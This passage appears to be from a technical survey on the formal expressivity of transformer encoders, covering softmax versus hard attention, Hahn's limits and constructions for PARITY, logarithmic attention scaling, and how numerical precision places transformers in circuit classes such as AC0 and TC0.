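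Their method multiplies by averaging twice. Take aabbb with an end marker, which makes six positions. The first layer gives every position the share of a's, 2/6. A ReLU then keeps this number at the positions that hold an a and sets it to zero elsewhere. The average of the result is

$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{2}{6}}{6} = \frac{4}{36}$$

which is the square of the number of a's over the square of the length. To put the b's over the same denominator, the network multiplies their number by the number of end markers, which is always 1, and gets 3/36. Since 4 is at least 3, it accepts. With five b's there are eight positions, the numbers are 4/64 and 5/64, and it rejects. A polynomial of degree $d$ takes at most $d$ attention layers.

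All the attention is uniform, so the construction works with softmax, and it needs neither masks nor position encodings. Sälzer and colleagues also proved that average-hard encoders without masks or position encodings recognise exactly the languages definable by combinations of polynomial inequalities between symbol counts. In such an encoder, all positions with the same letter hold the same vector in every layer, so a head can only choose which letters to average over. That leaves finitely many cases, each of which can be expressed as polynomial inequalities. Combinations of these inequalities cannot define PARITY.

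No program can decide, for every network with two layers of this kind, whether it accepts any string at all. Such a network can test whether given whole numbers solve a polynomial equation, and no program can decide for every such equation whether a solution exists.

C-RASP defines only linear comparisons and remainders, and so does temporal logic with counting if it lacks the arbitrary predicates. With those predicates, the logic also covers the squares example, which has only two letters, but only by storing the answers in the position encoding, whereas the new construction computes them.

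Sälzer and colleagues also trained softmax encoders to test whether the number of b's is at most the $k$-th power of the number of a's, for $k$ from 1 to 5. After training on strings of up to 500 symbols, the best networks correctly classified at least 99 per cent of new strings of those lengths and 94 to 97 per cent of strings of 501 to 1,000 symbols. Accuracy did not fall as $k$ rose, which is evidence against treating C-RASP as the limit of what transformers learn easily. However, these networks had not learned to recognise the languages, since they misclassified 3 to 6 per cent of the longer strings.

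### When softmax can imitate hard attention

MAJORITY, DYCK-1, SHUFFLE-DYCK-k and the polynomial comparisons need only uniform attention. The matching head for DYCK-k and the table lookup have to pick out particular positions, which softmax never does exactly.

Hahn proved a limit on how closely softmax attention can approximate average-hard attention. Suppose a softmax encoder has the same weights at every length and bounded position encodings, and its feed-forward layers cannot magnify small differences without limit. Then changing one symbol in an input of length $n$ changes any number in the network by at most a constant times $1/n$, whereas average-hard attention can switch from 0 to 1. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* works out what happens if the attention scores or the position encodings may grow with the length of the string.

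The difficulty with temporal logic is breaking ties. To evaluate "$\varphi$ **since** $\psi$", a head must attend to the latest earlier position of a certain kind. Let the score at position $j$ be $6n + 3j$ if the position is of that kind and $3j$ if it isn't. The extra $6n$ is larger than any difference between the $3j$ terms, so positions of that kind score highest, and the latest of them leads by at least 3. In a string of four symbols with such positions at 1 and 3, the scores are 27, 6, 33 and 12, and position 3 gets a weight of 0.998. For strings of any length, the output differs from that of hard attention by less than 1/4. A feed-forward layer then rounds everything below 1/4 to 0 and everything above 3/4 to 1, so errors don't build up from layer to layer.

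When the values are not just true or false, no such rounding is available. The scaling then depends on the gap $\gamma$ between the highest score and the rest. The conditions are:

| What softmax imitates | Factor on the scores | Position encoding |
|---|---|---|
| uniform attention | none | none needed |
| temporal logic (star-free languages) | $n$ | $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$ |
| temporal logic with counting | $n$ | also $i$, $i^2$ and the predicates |
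| any average-hard encoder | about $\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{n x}{\gamma}$ | as in the original |

Here $x$ is the largest number in the input vectors, or 1 if that is larger. In the first three rows, the weights stay the same at every length. In the two rows for temporal logic, the extra factor of $n$ can go in the position encodings instead of the scores. The third row covers Barceló and colleagues' whole lower bound, including FO[Mon]. The tie-breaking method avoids the shrinking gaps in their construction for **until**. DYCK-k falls under the last row, with a factor of at most about $n^3 \log n$.

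A smaller factor is enough when the gap does not shrink. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) uses a factor proportional to $\log n$, and *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) includes $\log n in its definition of softmax attention. Standard transformers have no such factor, but Chiang and Cholak, and later Nakanishi, found in experiments that adding one can help networks handle strings longer than those they were trained on.

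All these imitations are approximate. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved an exact version in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*. When numbers have about $\log n$ bits, for every average-hard encoder there is a softmax encoder with identical outputs, provided that a simple program may set the softmax encoder's parameters separately for each input length. Whether one fixed softmax encoder can do the same at every length is still open.

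## Why parity is both impossible and possible

In 2019 Hahn concluded that self-attention "cannot model periodic finite-state languages", meaning regular languages that are not star-free, of which PARITY is the simplest. The conclusion covered both hard and softmax attention. In 2022 Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer softmax encoder that recognises PARITY at every length. Both proofs are correct. Hahn's softmax theorem limits how confident the encoder can be, while Chiang and Cholak require only that its output probability fall on the right side of 1/2.

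### How a single symbol loses its influence

Hahn's limit for softmax encoders assumes fixed weights, bounded position encodings, and feed-forward layers and layer normalisation that are Lipschitz-continuous, which means that they can magnify a difference between two inputs by at most some fixed factor. All attention scores then lie between −A and A, for a number A that doesn't depend on the length n, and no position can receive a weight above

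$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)\,e^{-A}}$$

With A = 1, this is 0.45 for n = 10 and 0.007 for n = 1,000.

If the symbol at position i changes, the vector there may change a lot, but every other position gives it a weight of at most about 1/n, so their vectors change only by an amount proportional to 1/n. In the second layer, each of these positions combines one vector that has changed a lot, again with a weight of about 1/n, and many vectors that have each changed by about 1/n, so the total change is still proportional to 1/n. The constant of proportionality grows with each layer, but the number of layers is fixed. Hahn's encoder accepts or rejects based on the vector at an end marker, whose symbol never changes, so that vector also changes only by an amount proportional to 1/n.

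The sigmoid at the output turns a single number, the logit, into a probability. Take an encoder whose logit moves by at most 10/n when one symbol changes. Flipping any bit of a string in PARITY gives a string outside it, whose logit has to be negative. The logit of the original string must therefore be below 10/n, which limits how confident the encoder can be about any string in the language:

| | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
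|---|---|---|
| Largest effect of one symbol on the logit | 1 | 0.01 |
| Upper limit on the probability | 0.731 | 0.5025 |
| Lower limit on the cross-entropy | 0.45 bits | 0.993 bits |

Cross-entropy measures how little probability the encoder gives to the right answer. If p is the probability of acceptance, the cross-entropy is $-\log_2 p$ for a string in the language and $-\log_2(1-p)$ for a string outside it. It is 0 when the encoder is certain and right, and 1 bit when the encoder gives each answer probability 1/2.

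Hahn states the theorem for a network that predicts the next symbol. In the PARITY version, a string may end only after an even number of 1s, and as strings get longer the network's cross-entropy approaches that of a guess that ignores the string. DYCK-2 poses a similar problem. A closing bracket after `([]` must be round, and one after `[[]` must be square. These prefixes differ in one symbol, and when long prefixes differ this little, the network makes almost the same predictions for both, so it ends up guessing the type of bracket. A recurrent network avoids the problem because it can store the parity so far in its state, and changing one bit flips that state however long the string is.

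The theorem does not show that a softmax encoder must give wrong answers. Hahn explains that bounds on accuracy may be extremely hard to prove. For example, proving that softmax transformers make errors when they evaluate Boolean formulas would solve a long-standing open problem by separating a version of TC0 from NC1.

### The encoder that recognises PARITY

Let k be the number of 1s in the string, and let n be the string's length including a start symbol at position 0. For 10110, k = 3 and n = 6. Chiang and Cholak's encoder finds position k and checks whether k is odd. Its position encoding gives each position i the numbers i/n and $(-1)^i$.

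1. In the first attention layer all scores are zero, so every position receives plain averages over the string. The proportion of 1s is k/n = 3/6, and the proportion of start symbols is 1/n = 1/6.
2. The first feed-forward layer marks position k. It combines i/n, k/n and 1/n into

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(k-i+1)}{n}$$

which is 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise. At position 2 it gives (0 − 2 + 2)/6 = 0, at position 3 it gives (0 − 0 + 1)/6 = 1/6, and at position 4 all three terms are 0.

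3. In the second attention layer, two heads at the start symbol collect the mark. One head favours odd positions and the other favours even positions, and the second head reverses the sign of what it collects.
4. The output layer applies the sigmoid to the sum of the two heads.

If the scores in the second layer are 1 for favoured positions and −1 for the others, the weights on 10110 are:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
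|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in the odd head | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 |
| Weight in the even head | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 |

The odd head contributes 0.294/6 = 0.049 and the even head contributes −0.040/6 = −0.007. The logit is therefore 0.042, which gives a probability of 0.511, so the encoder accepts. On 10111 the mark moves to position 4, which is even, so the logit is −0.042 and the encoder rejects. If the string contains no 1s, the mark falls on the start symbol at position 0, and the encoder also rejects.

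If n is even and the scores are ±c, the logit is

$$(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

For odd n the formula is more complicated because there is one more even position than odd, but the sign is still right. The factor $\tanh c$ is always below 1. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the logit has a magnitude of about 0.0000015, and the encoder accepts strings in PARITY with probability 0.5000004. This margin shrinks like $1/n^2$, even faster than Hahn's argument requires. Chiang and Cholak implemented the encoder and tested it on strings of 1 to 1,000 symbols. It classified them all correctly, but its cross-entropy quickly approached 1 bit as the strings got longer.

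### Two definitions of recognition

Strobl and colleagues resolve the apparent contradiction in their survey by separating two definitions of recognition. Under the usual one, an encoder recognises a language if it gives a probability of at least 1/2 to every string in the language and less than 1/2 to every other string. The stricter one also requires the cross-entropy to stay within a fixed limit for every string.

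For example, a cross-entropy limit of half a bit requires a probability of at least 0.707 for strings in the language and at most 0.293 for the rest. Flipping one bit moves a string into or out of PARITY, so it must change the logit by at least 1.76. An encoder whose logit changes by at most 10/n when one symbol changes can't achieve this for any n of 6 or more. The PARITY encoder meets the usual definition at every length, but no encoder that satisfies Hahn's assumptions can do the same for the stricter one.

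Larger weights in the output layer can widen the margin for inputs up to any chosen length. Multiplying the logit by two million gives a probability of about 0.95 for n = 1,000, but only 0.51 for n = 10,000. Hahn notes more generally that for any maximum length there is a transformer with low cross-entropy, but its weights or its numbers of layers and heads have to grow with that length.

### What epsilon does

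Layer normalisation can also widen the margin. It divides each vector by $\sqrt{\mathrm{variance} + \varepsilon}$, and Chiang and Cholak use this division to magnify the logit s. They first store every number in the network together with its negative, so that the mean is always zero and subtracting it changes nothing. An extra layer then erases everything except s and −s. For the pair (s, −s) alone, normalisation gives

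$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

and its negative. If ε = 0, the result is exactly 1 or −1, however small s is. The output layer can multiply it by 3 to get a probability of 0.95 or 0.05 at every length, and larger factors bring the cross-entropy as close to zero as desired.

With ε = 0.00001, the value Chiang and Cholak used in training, the logit 0.042 from the example becomes 0.997, but the logit 0.0000015 for n = 1,000 becomes only 0.0005. Multiplying that by 3 gives a probability of 0.5004. The division can magnify a number by at most $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or about 316 times here, so the probability still approaches 0.5 as n grows. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, the encoder with a positive ε had a lower cross-entropy than the one without layer normalisation, but its cross-entropy still rose towards 1 bit as the strings got longer. With ε = 0, the cross-entropy stayed the same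 at every length.

Layer normalisation is Lipschitz-continuous only if ε is positive, so Hahn's theorem covers networks with a positive ε but not those with ε = 0. Svete and colleagues use a positive ε, as is usual in practice, where their proofs involve layer normalisation.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, worked out how much layer normalisation must magnify its input for a transformer to compute PARITY. They use average sensitivity, which is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. It is n for PARITY and about $\sqrt{n}$ for MAJORITY. If the weights and position encodings stay within fixed limits, a network can output values near 1 and −1 for PARITY only if the average square of the magnification grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$. MAJORITY requires no such growth on average.

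Hahn and Rofin also trained encoders on strings of one length at a time. The encoders that fitted PARITY at longer lengths had larger weights, stronger magnification or both. Encoders trained on functions with lower sensitivity showed no such dependence on length.

### Position encodings that grow

Chiang and Cholak's encoding i/n has the drawback that it changes at every position whenever n changes. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed it with a three-layer softmax encoder whose position encoding depends only on i. They use the fact that one layer of uniform attention can compute any function f of the length, provided that position i holds the number

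$$p(i) = i\,f(i) - (i-1)\,f(i-1)$$

These numbers sum to n f(n) over positions 1 to n, so their average is f(n). For f(n) = 1/n, for example, position 1 holds 1 and the rest hold 0. With functions of n available at every position, the encoder can direct almost all of its attention to position k and read $(-1)^k$ there. But the attention scores have to grow with n, and Kozachinskiy and Steifer gave no bound on how fast their position encodings grow.

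*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) supplied such a bound, but its encoder has a fourth layer. The position encodings grow no faster than a polynomial in i, and the encoder also works with future masking and without layer normalisation. For long strings with at least one 1 but not too many, the score at position k exceeds all others by an amount that grows like $n^6$, so softmax gives position k nearly all the weight and the output is close to 1 or −1. If a string may contain many 1s, the encoder first splits it into a fixed number of interleaved strings with fewer 1s each. It then finds their parities in parallel and combines them in the last feed-forward layer.

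This encoder keeps a fixed margin on long strings even though it uses softmax and has the same weights at every length. It doesn't contradict Hahn's theorem, which requires position encodings to stay within a fixed range. When the encodings can grow, attention scores can grow too, so a single position can receive almost all the attention weight in a string of any length. However, the encoding becomes impractically large, because it includes $i^{10}$, which exceeds the largest standard 32-bit floating-point number from about position 7,100.

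Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that a one-layer encoder can't recognise PARITY, whatever its position encoding and however precise its numbers. Only the heads at the last position affect whether a one-layer encoder accepts. Each head divides one sum by another, and each earlier position adds one of two fixed numbers to each sum, depending on its bit. Acceptance therefore depends on a fixed number of polynomial inequalities in the bits, whose degree doesn't grow with n. Kane proved in 2014 that the average sensitivity of such an inequality is at most about $\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. PARITY has average sensitivity n, so one layer isn't enough, though it is enough for MAJORITY, whose average sensitivity is about $\sqrt{n}$. Since Chiang and Cholak's encoder recognises PARITY with two layers, two is the minimum.

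### FIRST and attention that fades with length

Hahn's argument also applies to a much easier language that Chiang and Cholak call FIRST, the set of bit strings that start with a 1. An encoder needs to look at only the first position, but changing the symbol there changes the right answer, so under Hahn's assumptions the encoder's confidence has to fall as strings get longer.

Chiang and Cholak's exact encoder for FIRST gives position 1 a score of c and all other positions a score of 0. Only position 1 has a non-zero value, so nothing else can affect the sum. The logit is

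$$s = \pm\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{c}}{e^{c} + n - 1}$$

with a plus sign if the string starts with a 1. For c = 1 it is 0.116 in size for n = 10 and 0.0014 for n = 1,000. The sign is always right.

A trained network is unlikely to set the values at all other positions to exactly zero, because the symbols' vectors start out random and every layer passes them on. Chiang and Cholak therefore analysed a flawed encoder in which each 1 contributes +1/2, and each 0 and the start symbol contribute −1/2. It gives the right answer on every string only if $e^c > n - 1$. With c = 3, it correctly accepts a 1 followed by 19 zeros but rejects a 1 followed by 20 zeros, because the zeros and the start symbol together outweigh the first symbol. Training on short strings does not require the network to learn a larger c.

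The networks that Chiang and Cholak trained failed in this way. The training strings had n = 10, 30, 100 or 300, the test strings had n = 1,000, and the results for each setting were averaged over 20 runs. No setting gave perfect accuracy, and the networks trained on the shortest strings did hardly better than chance. The shorter the training strings, the less weight the networks gave to the first position of the test strings.

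Multiplying all attention scores by log n fixes the problem. With c = 1, $e^c$ becomes n, and position 1 gets weight n/(2n − 1), which is more than a half at every length. The flawed encoder now gives the right answer on every string, and the exact encoder's logit stays between 1/4 and 1/2 in magnitude. When Chiang and Cholak trained networks with this change, all of them reached perfect accuracy on the long strings, whatever the training length.

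They also tested the change on translation from English to Vietnamese, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one:

| Training and test sentences | Standard attention | Scores multiplied by log n |
|---|---|---|
| same range of lengths | 32.6 | 32.5 |
| training up to 20 tokens, test over 20 tokens | 11.4 | 12.4 |

The difference in the second row is statistically significant, and the one in the first row is not.

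Multiplying by log n helps one position stand out from many others, but PARITY depends on all positions equally. Hahn and Rofin showed that the scaling does not remove the difficulty with PARITY, at least when it is applied in the input layer. Their bound requires no extra magnification for FIRST, which has an average sensitivity of 1, so it distinguishes FIRST from PARITY. Under the simple 1/n bound, both languages appear hard.

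Researchers have since adapted the scaling for large models. Nakanishi's Scalable Softmax, which *TabICLv2* (2026) describes, multiplies the scores by s log n, where each head learns its own s. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a constant factor of 1.5 improved retrieval from longer texts, and a factor that grew logarithmically with position improved it further. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) traces retrieval failures to the same cause, which is that softmax spreads its weight more thinly as the number of documents grows.

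The measured gains from logarithmic scaling vary by task. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) tested a model with and without it on texts of about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 99 to 100 per cent on finding a single planted fact and from 92 to 98 per cent on a version with several keys, but only from 17 to 19 per cent on a variable-tracking task.

A factor of log n also isn't right for every head. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, note that earlier proposals range from $(\log n)^{1/2}$ to $(\log n)^2$. They prove that the right factor depends on how many other positions score close to the maximum. If the factor is too small, attention fails to separate the top scores, and if it is too large, attention collapses onto very few positions. In FIRST, all the competitors trail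 the top score by the same amount c, and a factor proportional to log n is enough. *AdaRoPE* (2026) likewise argues that different heads need different factors.

### Quoting the theorem with its definition

Hahn showed that a softmax encoder with fixed weights, position encodings within a fixed range and Lipschitz-continuous layers cannot keep its cross-entropy on PARITY below any fixed level under 1 bit at every length. Summaries that omit these conditions are often false. For example, *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that a transformer cannot recognise parity in one pass, but Chiang and Cholak's encoder does so.

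Kozachinskiy and Steifer include the definition when they summarise Hahn's result as showing that transformers that recognise parity must have low confidence. This still needs the condition on position encodings, because the four-layer encoder they later built with Wałęga keeps a fixed margin on long strings. Hahn and Rofin say that layer normalisation allows transformers to express parity. That is right if the network has to output values near 1 and −1, as in their analysis, but Chiang and Cholak's basic encoder classifies every string correctly without layer normalisation.

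An encoder counts as recognising PARITY even if it accepts the right strings with a probability of only 0.5000004. Such an encoder exists, but training may not find it, and Chiang and Cholak tried to train one and failed. They treat recognising a language, reaching low cross-entropy on it and learning it as three separate questions. They doubt that cross-entropy is a useful measure of expressivity, because whether an encoder can reach a low value can depend on a detail as small as ε. But the weak influence of a single symbol, which Hahn identified, also explains why their trained networks failed on FIRST.

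## How numerical precision sets the ceiling

Chiang and Cholak's encoder for PARITY works on inputs of every length only because exact arithmetic can distinguish ever smaller logits from zero. Real networks usually store each number in 16 or 32 bits.

With any fixed number of bits, attention fails on long enough strings. The smallest positive number in the standard 16-bit format is about 0.00000006, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over more than about 34 million positions gives each of them a weight of exactly zero. Errors can start at much shorter lengths, because the format keeps only 11 significant bits and rounds 2,048 + 1 back to 2,048. If every score is zero, each exponential is 1, and a program that adds them one at a time never gets a total above 2,048. On a string of 128,000 symbols, the weights would then add up to 62.5 instead of 1. Software can avoid this error by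 adding in a different order or keeping the total in a wider format.

Theorists therefore either keep the number of bits constant or let it grow with the logarithm of the string's length n. If the number is constant, which languages an encoder can recognise depends on when the network rounds.

### Constant precision with exact averages

Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, studied unmasked softmax encoders whose numbers have a constant number of bits and whose position encodings are sine and cosine waves with rational frequencies. They proved that every language such an encoder recognises has a formula in FOC[+; MOD], a version of first-order logic with counting. Formulas in this logic can refer to the symbol at a position and to the remainder of the position modulo a fixed number, but not to the order of two positions. They can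 also count positions, then add and compare the counts. For example, this formula defines the strings with twice as many 1s as 0s:

$$\exists x\, \exists y\; \big( \exists^{=x} p\; Q_0(p) \,\wedge\, \exists^{=y} p\; Q_1(p) \,\wedge\, 2x = y \big)$$

Every formula in the logic is equivalent to one that counts the positions of each of a fixed number of kinds, such as "1s at even positions", and checks linear equations and inequalities between the counts. The logic can therefore define MAJORITY. It can also define (ab)\*, because the remainder predicates distinguish odd positions from even ones.

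This logic cannot define a\*b\*. Let M be a common multiple of all the moduli in a formula, and take the string of M a's followed by M b's. Swapping the symbols at positions 1 and M + 1 takes the string out of the language. But the two positions leave the same remainder for every modulus, so the swap changes none of the counts, and the formula is true of both strings or neither.

These encoders cannot recognise PARITY either. Suppose the length is fixed and 1s appear only at positions that leave remainder 1 on division by M. As the number of 1s rises, every count changes linearly, so each equation or inequality switches between true and false at most twice. Parity switches with every added 1, so a fixed number of equations and inequalities cannot track it on long enough inputs.

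FOC[+; MOD] can define MAJORITY, which is outside AC0, but not a\*b\*, which is in AC0, so neither class contains the other. Both are smaller than TC0, the class of constant-depth circuits with majority gates.

The proof relies on the fact that numbers with a constant number of bits take only finitely many values. A formula can list every possible input to a score, an exponential or a feed-forward layer, together with the result. Only the average over positions needs counting. Chiang and colleagues write the output of attention as a ratio of two averages, because plain sums could overflow:

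$$c_i = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e^{s_{i,j}}\, v_j}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e^{s_{i,j}}}$$

For each binary digit, a counting quantifier counts the positions that have a 1 in that digit, and adding the counts gives the average. The proof assumes that the network computes each average exactly before rounding it.

Under this assumption, one head can recognise MAJORITY with a single bit after the binary point. A start symbol with value 0 comes before the string, each 1 has value 1, each 0 has value 0, and all scores are equal. If k of the n symbols are 1s, the average is k/(n + 1). This is at least 1/2 exactly when the string has more 1s than 0s, so rounding down to a multiple of 1/2 gives 1/2 for those strings and 0 for all others. On 1101 the average is 3/5, which rounds to 1/2, so the encoder accepts. On 1001 it is 2/5, which rounds to 0, so the encoder rejects.

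Chiang and colleagues also proved a lower bound, showing that a softmax encoder with exact arithmetic can recognise every language the logic defines. The encoder marks the relevant kinds of position, averages the marks with uniform attention, and checks the linear conditions in feed-forward layers. The logic is therefore at least as expressive as encoders with constant precision and at most as expressive as encoders with exact arithmetic, but it need not match either.

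### Rounding after every addition

Kolaitis and Sengupta state that with constant precision, softmax and average-hard encoders recognise only languages in AC0. The one-bit head for MAJORITY is a counterexample if the network averages exactly before rounding. They credit the statement partly to Chiang and colleagues, whose logic can define MAJORITY, which is not in AC0. Elsewhere in their survey, they correctly describe Chiang and colleagues' result as a proof that these encoders recognise only languages in TC0.

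Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that masked softmax transformers with a constant number of bits of precision recognise only languages in AC0, even if the width of their vectors grows polynomially with the input length n. The proof applies to networks that add numbers one at a time from left to right, round the total after each addition, and replace any total that is too large with the largest available number.

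A running total that is rounded after each addition can be treated as the state of a finite automaton, with the next number as the symbol it reads. Rounded addition preserves order, so if one total is at least as large as another, it still is after the same number is added to both. If a series of additions raises the total from x to a larger number y, repeating the series takes y to a total at least as large as y, and further repetitions cannot return it to x. The same reasoning applies to a series that lowers the total. Repeating a series of additions therefore never cycles through different totals, so this automaton recognises only star-free languages, all of which are in AC0.

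A tally limited to the whole numbers from −3 to 3 can give the wrong answer for MAJORITY. Suppose it adds 1 for each 1 and subtracts 1 for each 0. On 111110000 it rises to 3, stays there for the last two 1s, and then falls by four to −1. A negative tally should mean more 0s than 1s, but the string has five 1s and four 0s.

Li and colleagues argue that rounding after every addition is more realistic because hardware works that way. But they note that a program could also add numbers in a tree, first in pairs and then in pairs of pairs, and they leave that case for future work. The order of addition affects how far a network can count. In the 16-bit format, adding 32,768 ones in a tree gives an exact total, but if they are added one at a time, the total stops growing at 2,048.

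### Exact classes with a constant number of bits

Li and Cotterell found exactly which languages transformers can recognise with softmax attention, strict future masking, no position encoding, and numbers that take finitely many values. These are the languages definable in temporal logic with "at some earlier position" as the only temporal operator. Their proof uses the rounding of attention weights. A weight is either zero or at least as large as the smallest positive number the network can represent. If that number were 1/4 and the network rounded down, at most four positions could have a non-zero weight, because the weights would sum to at most 1.

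A head's output therefore depends only on how many earlier positions hold each kind of vector, counted up to some fixed limit. The logic can express such counts. For example, "at least two earlier a's" means that some earlier a has another a before it.

The argument works only if the weights add up to at most about 1. If the softmax denominator stopped growing at a finite number, as in the 16-bit example, any number of positions could keep a non-zero weight and the bound would fail.

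In the other direction, an encoder has to compute "there is an earlier a" at every position, although its attention fades when there are many a's. Li and Cotterell solve this with two layers. Suppose that attention works when there is one earlier a but gives zero when there are two or more. On ababa, the network computes:

| | a | b | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first layer: attend to earlier a's | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
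| mark each a where the first layer gave 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| second layer: attend to earlier marks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| first layer or second layer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer fails at the last two positions, but it works at the second a and marks it. The second layer detects this mark from every later position. There are never more marks than a head can attend to at once, so the second layer's attention never fades.

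Under these assumptions, average-hard attention recognises the same languages as softmax attention, and both recognise fewer than rightmost-hard attention. A rightmost-hard head copies from a single position with a weight of 1, which never rounds to zero. At higher precision, averaging has the advantage of being able to count.

Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, found the exact class of languages recognised by the encoder–decoder design that Vaswani and colleagues proposed for translation. An unmasked encoder reads the input, and a masked decoder generates symbols while attending to the encoder's output. The network accepts if it ever generates a designated accepting symbol. The result assumes softmax attention, fixed-size floating-point numbers and no position encodings.

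They also fix the order of addition, because rounded addition can give different totals in different orders. With three significant bits, (1 + 4) + 5 is 10, but 1 + (4 + 5) is 8, because 9 rounds to 8. If they added in order of position, the total could depend on how the symbols are arranged, so they always add from smallest to largest. The total then depends only on how often each number occurs, up to some limit.

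These networks recognise exactly the commutative star-free languages. Membership in such a language depends only on how many times each symbol occurs, counted up to a fixed limit. The strings with exactly five a's form such a language, but the strings with more a's than b's do not. Letting the networks generate symbols adds no languages, because the output either ends or settles into a repeating cycle of distinct symbols.

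With exact arithmetic and no position encodings, the reverse holds for these two examples. Averages depend only on the proportions of the symbols, so a network can test whether a's outnumber b's but cannot tell five a's from ten. With rounding, the totals can depend on absolute numbers. Suppose a network rounds attention weights to the nearest multiple of 1/4. Three equal weights of 1/3 each become 1/4 and add up to 3/4, while six equal weights of 1/6 each become 1/4 and add up to 3/2. Without rounding, both totals would be 1.

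The four results on constant precision give different answers for the same languages:

| | Chiang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Li and Cotterell | Ahvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | after an exact average | after every addition, in order of position | of each attention weight | after every addition, smallest number first |
| Type of result | upper bound | upper bound, exact if width may grow | exact | exact |
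| a\*b\* | no | yes | yes | no |
| (ab)\* | yes | yes | no | no |
| exactly five a's | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| MAJORITY | yes | no | no | no |
| PARITY | no | no | no | no |

A "yes" under an upper bound means only that the theorem does not rule the language out. Masking and position encodings explain some of the differences. As with hard attention, unmasked encoders whose position encodings repeat cannot recognise a\*b\*, but masked networks can. The different answers for MAJORITY come from rounding.

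### One layer as a threshold circuit

If the number of bits of precision grows with log n, a network can count to n and store a position. The languages it recognises are then in TC0, provided it rounds only after adding everything up. The proof replaces each layer with a constant-depth circuit. The scores (2, 5, 5, 1) and values (1, 0, 1, 0) from the first section show how this works for one head at one position.

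1. **Score.** The score of position j depends on the vectors at positions i and j, which together have some multiple of log n bits. As in Hao and colleagues' proof for hard attention, a circuit can store any function of so few bits as a table with polynomially many rows.
2. **Exponentiate.** Another table turns each score into its exponential. Rounded to whole numbers, the exponentials are 7, 148, 148 and 3.
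3. **Sum.** The circuit needs the total of the exponentials, 306, and the total of the exponentials multiplied by the values, 7 + 148 = 155. A simple method is to write each number as a row of 1s. With 256 wires for each position, 306 of the 1,024 wires carry a 1. MAJORITY gates then identify the total by the same threshold tests as in the circuit for PARITY.
4. **Divide.** A table with a row for each pair of totals gives 155/306, or about 0.507. The exact softmax result is 0.508.

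A lookup table can also compute the feed-forward layer. Each step has constant depth and the number of layers doesn't grow with n, so the whole circuit has constant depth. Only the attention sum needs MAJORITY gates, because it is the only step that combines all n positions. Leftmost-hard attention copies one value instead of adding, so its circuits stay in AC0.

Writing numbers as rows of 1s works for whole numbers up to some power of n. Floating-point numbers whose exponents have about log n bits can be as large as $2^n$, so writing them this way would need far too many wires. For these, the proofs use the stronger fact that threshold circuits can add n numbers even if each has polynomially many bits.

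### How the bound became tighter

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved the first result of this kind in 2022. Strobl and colleagues report that it placed average-hard encoders in non-uniform TC0, with rounding in operations such as reciprocals and square roots.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal removed the restriction to average-hard attention. They showed that a transformer whose numbers have about log n bits is in TC0 whatever its attention function, because tables can represent any function of so few bits. They also made the circuits L-uniform, which is the looser kind of uniformity.

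Strobl proved the same upper bound for average-hard attention in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023) by replacing the part of Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit that computes softmax.

*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) tightened the pair's earlier result by showing that the circuits can be DLOGTIME-uniform, a strict form of uniformity. FOM[BIT] can therefore define every language that log-precision transformers recognise.

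All of these proofs assumed about log n bits, so transformers with more precise numbers might have exceeded the bound. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) closed most of this gap. Its proof for average-hard attention needs no rounding. If the weights are rational and the network has no layer normalisation, every number in it is also rational. To add n fractions, the circuit multiplies all the denominators to get a common one, which makes the numbers about n times as long. With position encodings of p bits, the numbers have on the order of $p\,n^L$ bits after L layers. For three layers and a string of 1,000 symbols, this is about a billion times p, but it is still polynomial in n. Threshold circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of this length, and Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved the case of division in 2002.

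Softmax requires rounding because exponentials are usually irrational. Chiang showed that the bound still holds if the numbers have polynomially many bits. The circuit approximates each exponential with the first terms of its Taylor series, and the number of terms it needs is proportional to the number of bits.

These theorems still depend on a choice of rounding, and Chiang assumes that sums are exact before the network rounds them. He therefore proved another version that requires only an accurate final output. For any softmax encoder and any polynomial q, a TC0 circuit family can compute the output to within $2^{-q(n)}$. Each operation in the encoder magnifies an error by at most a factor proportional to n, and the number of operations from input to output is constant. The errors therefore grow only polynomially, and a few more bits at the start compensate for them.

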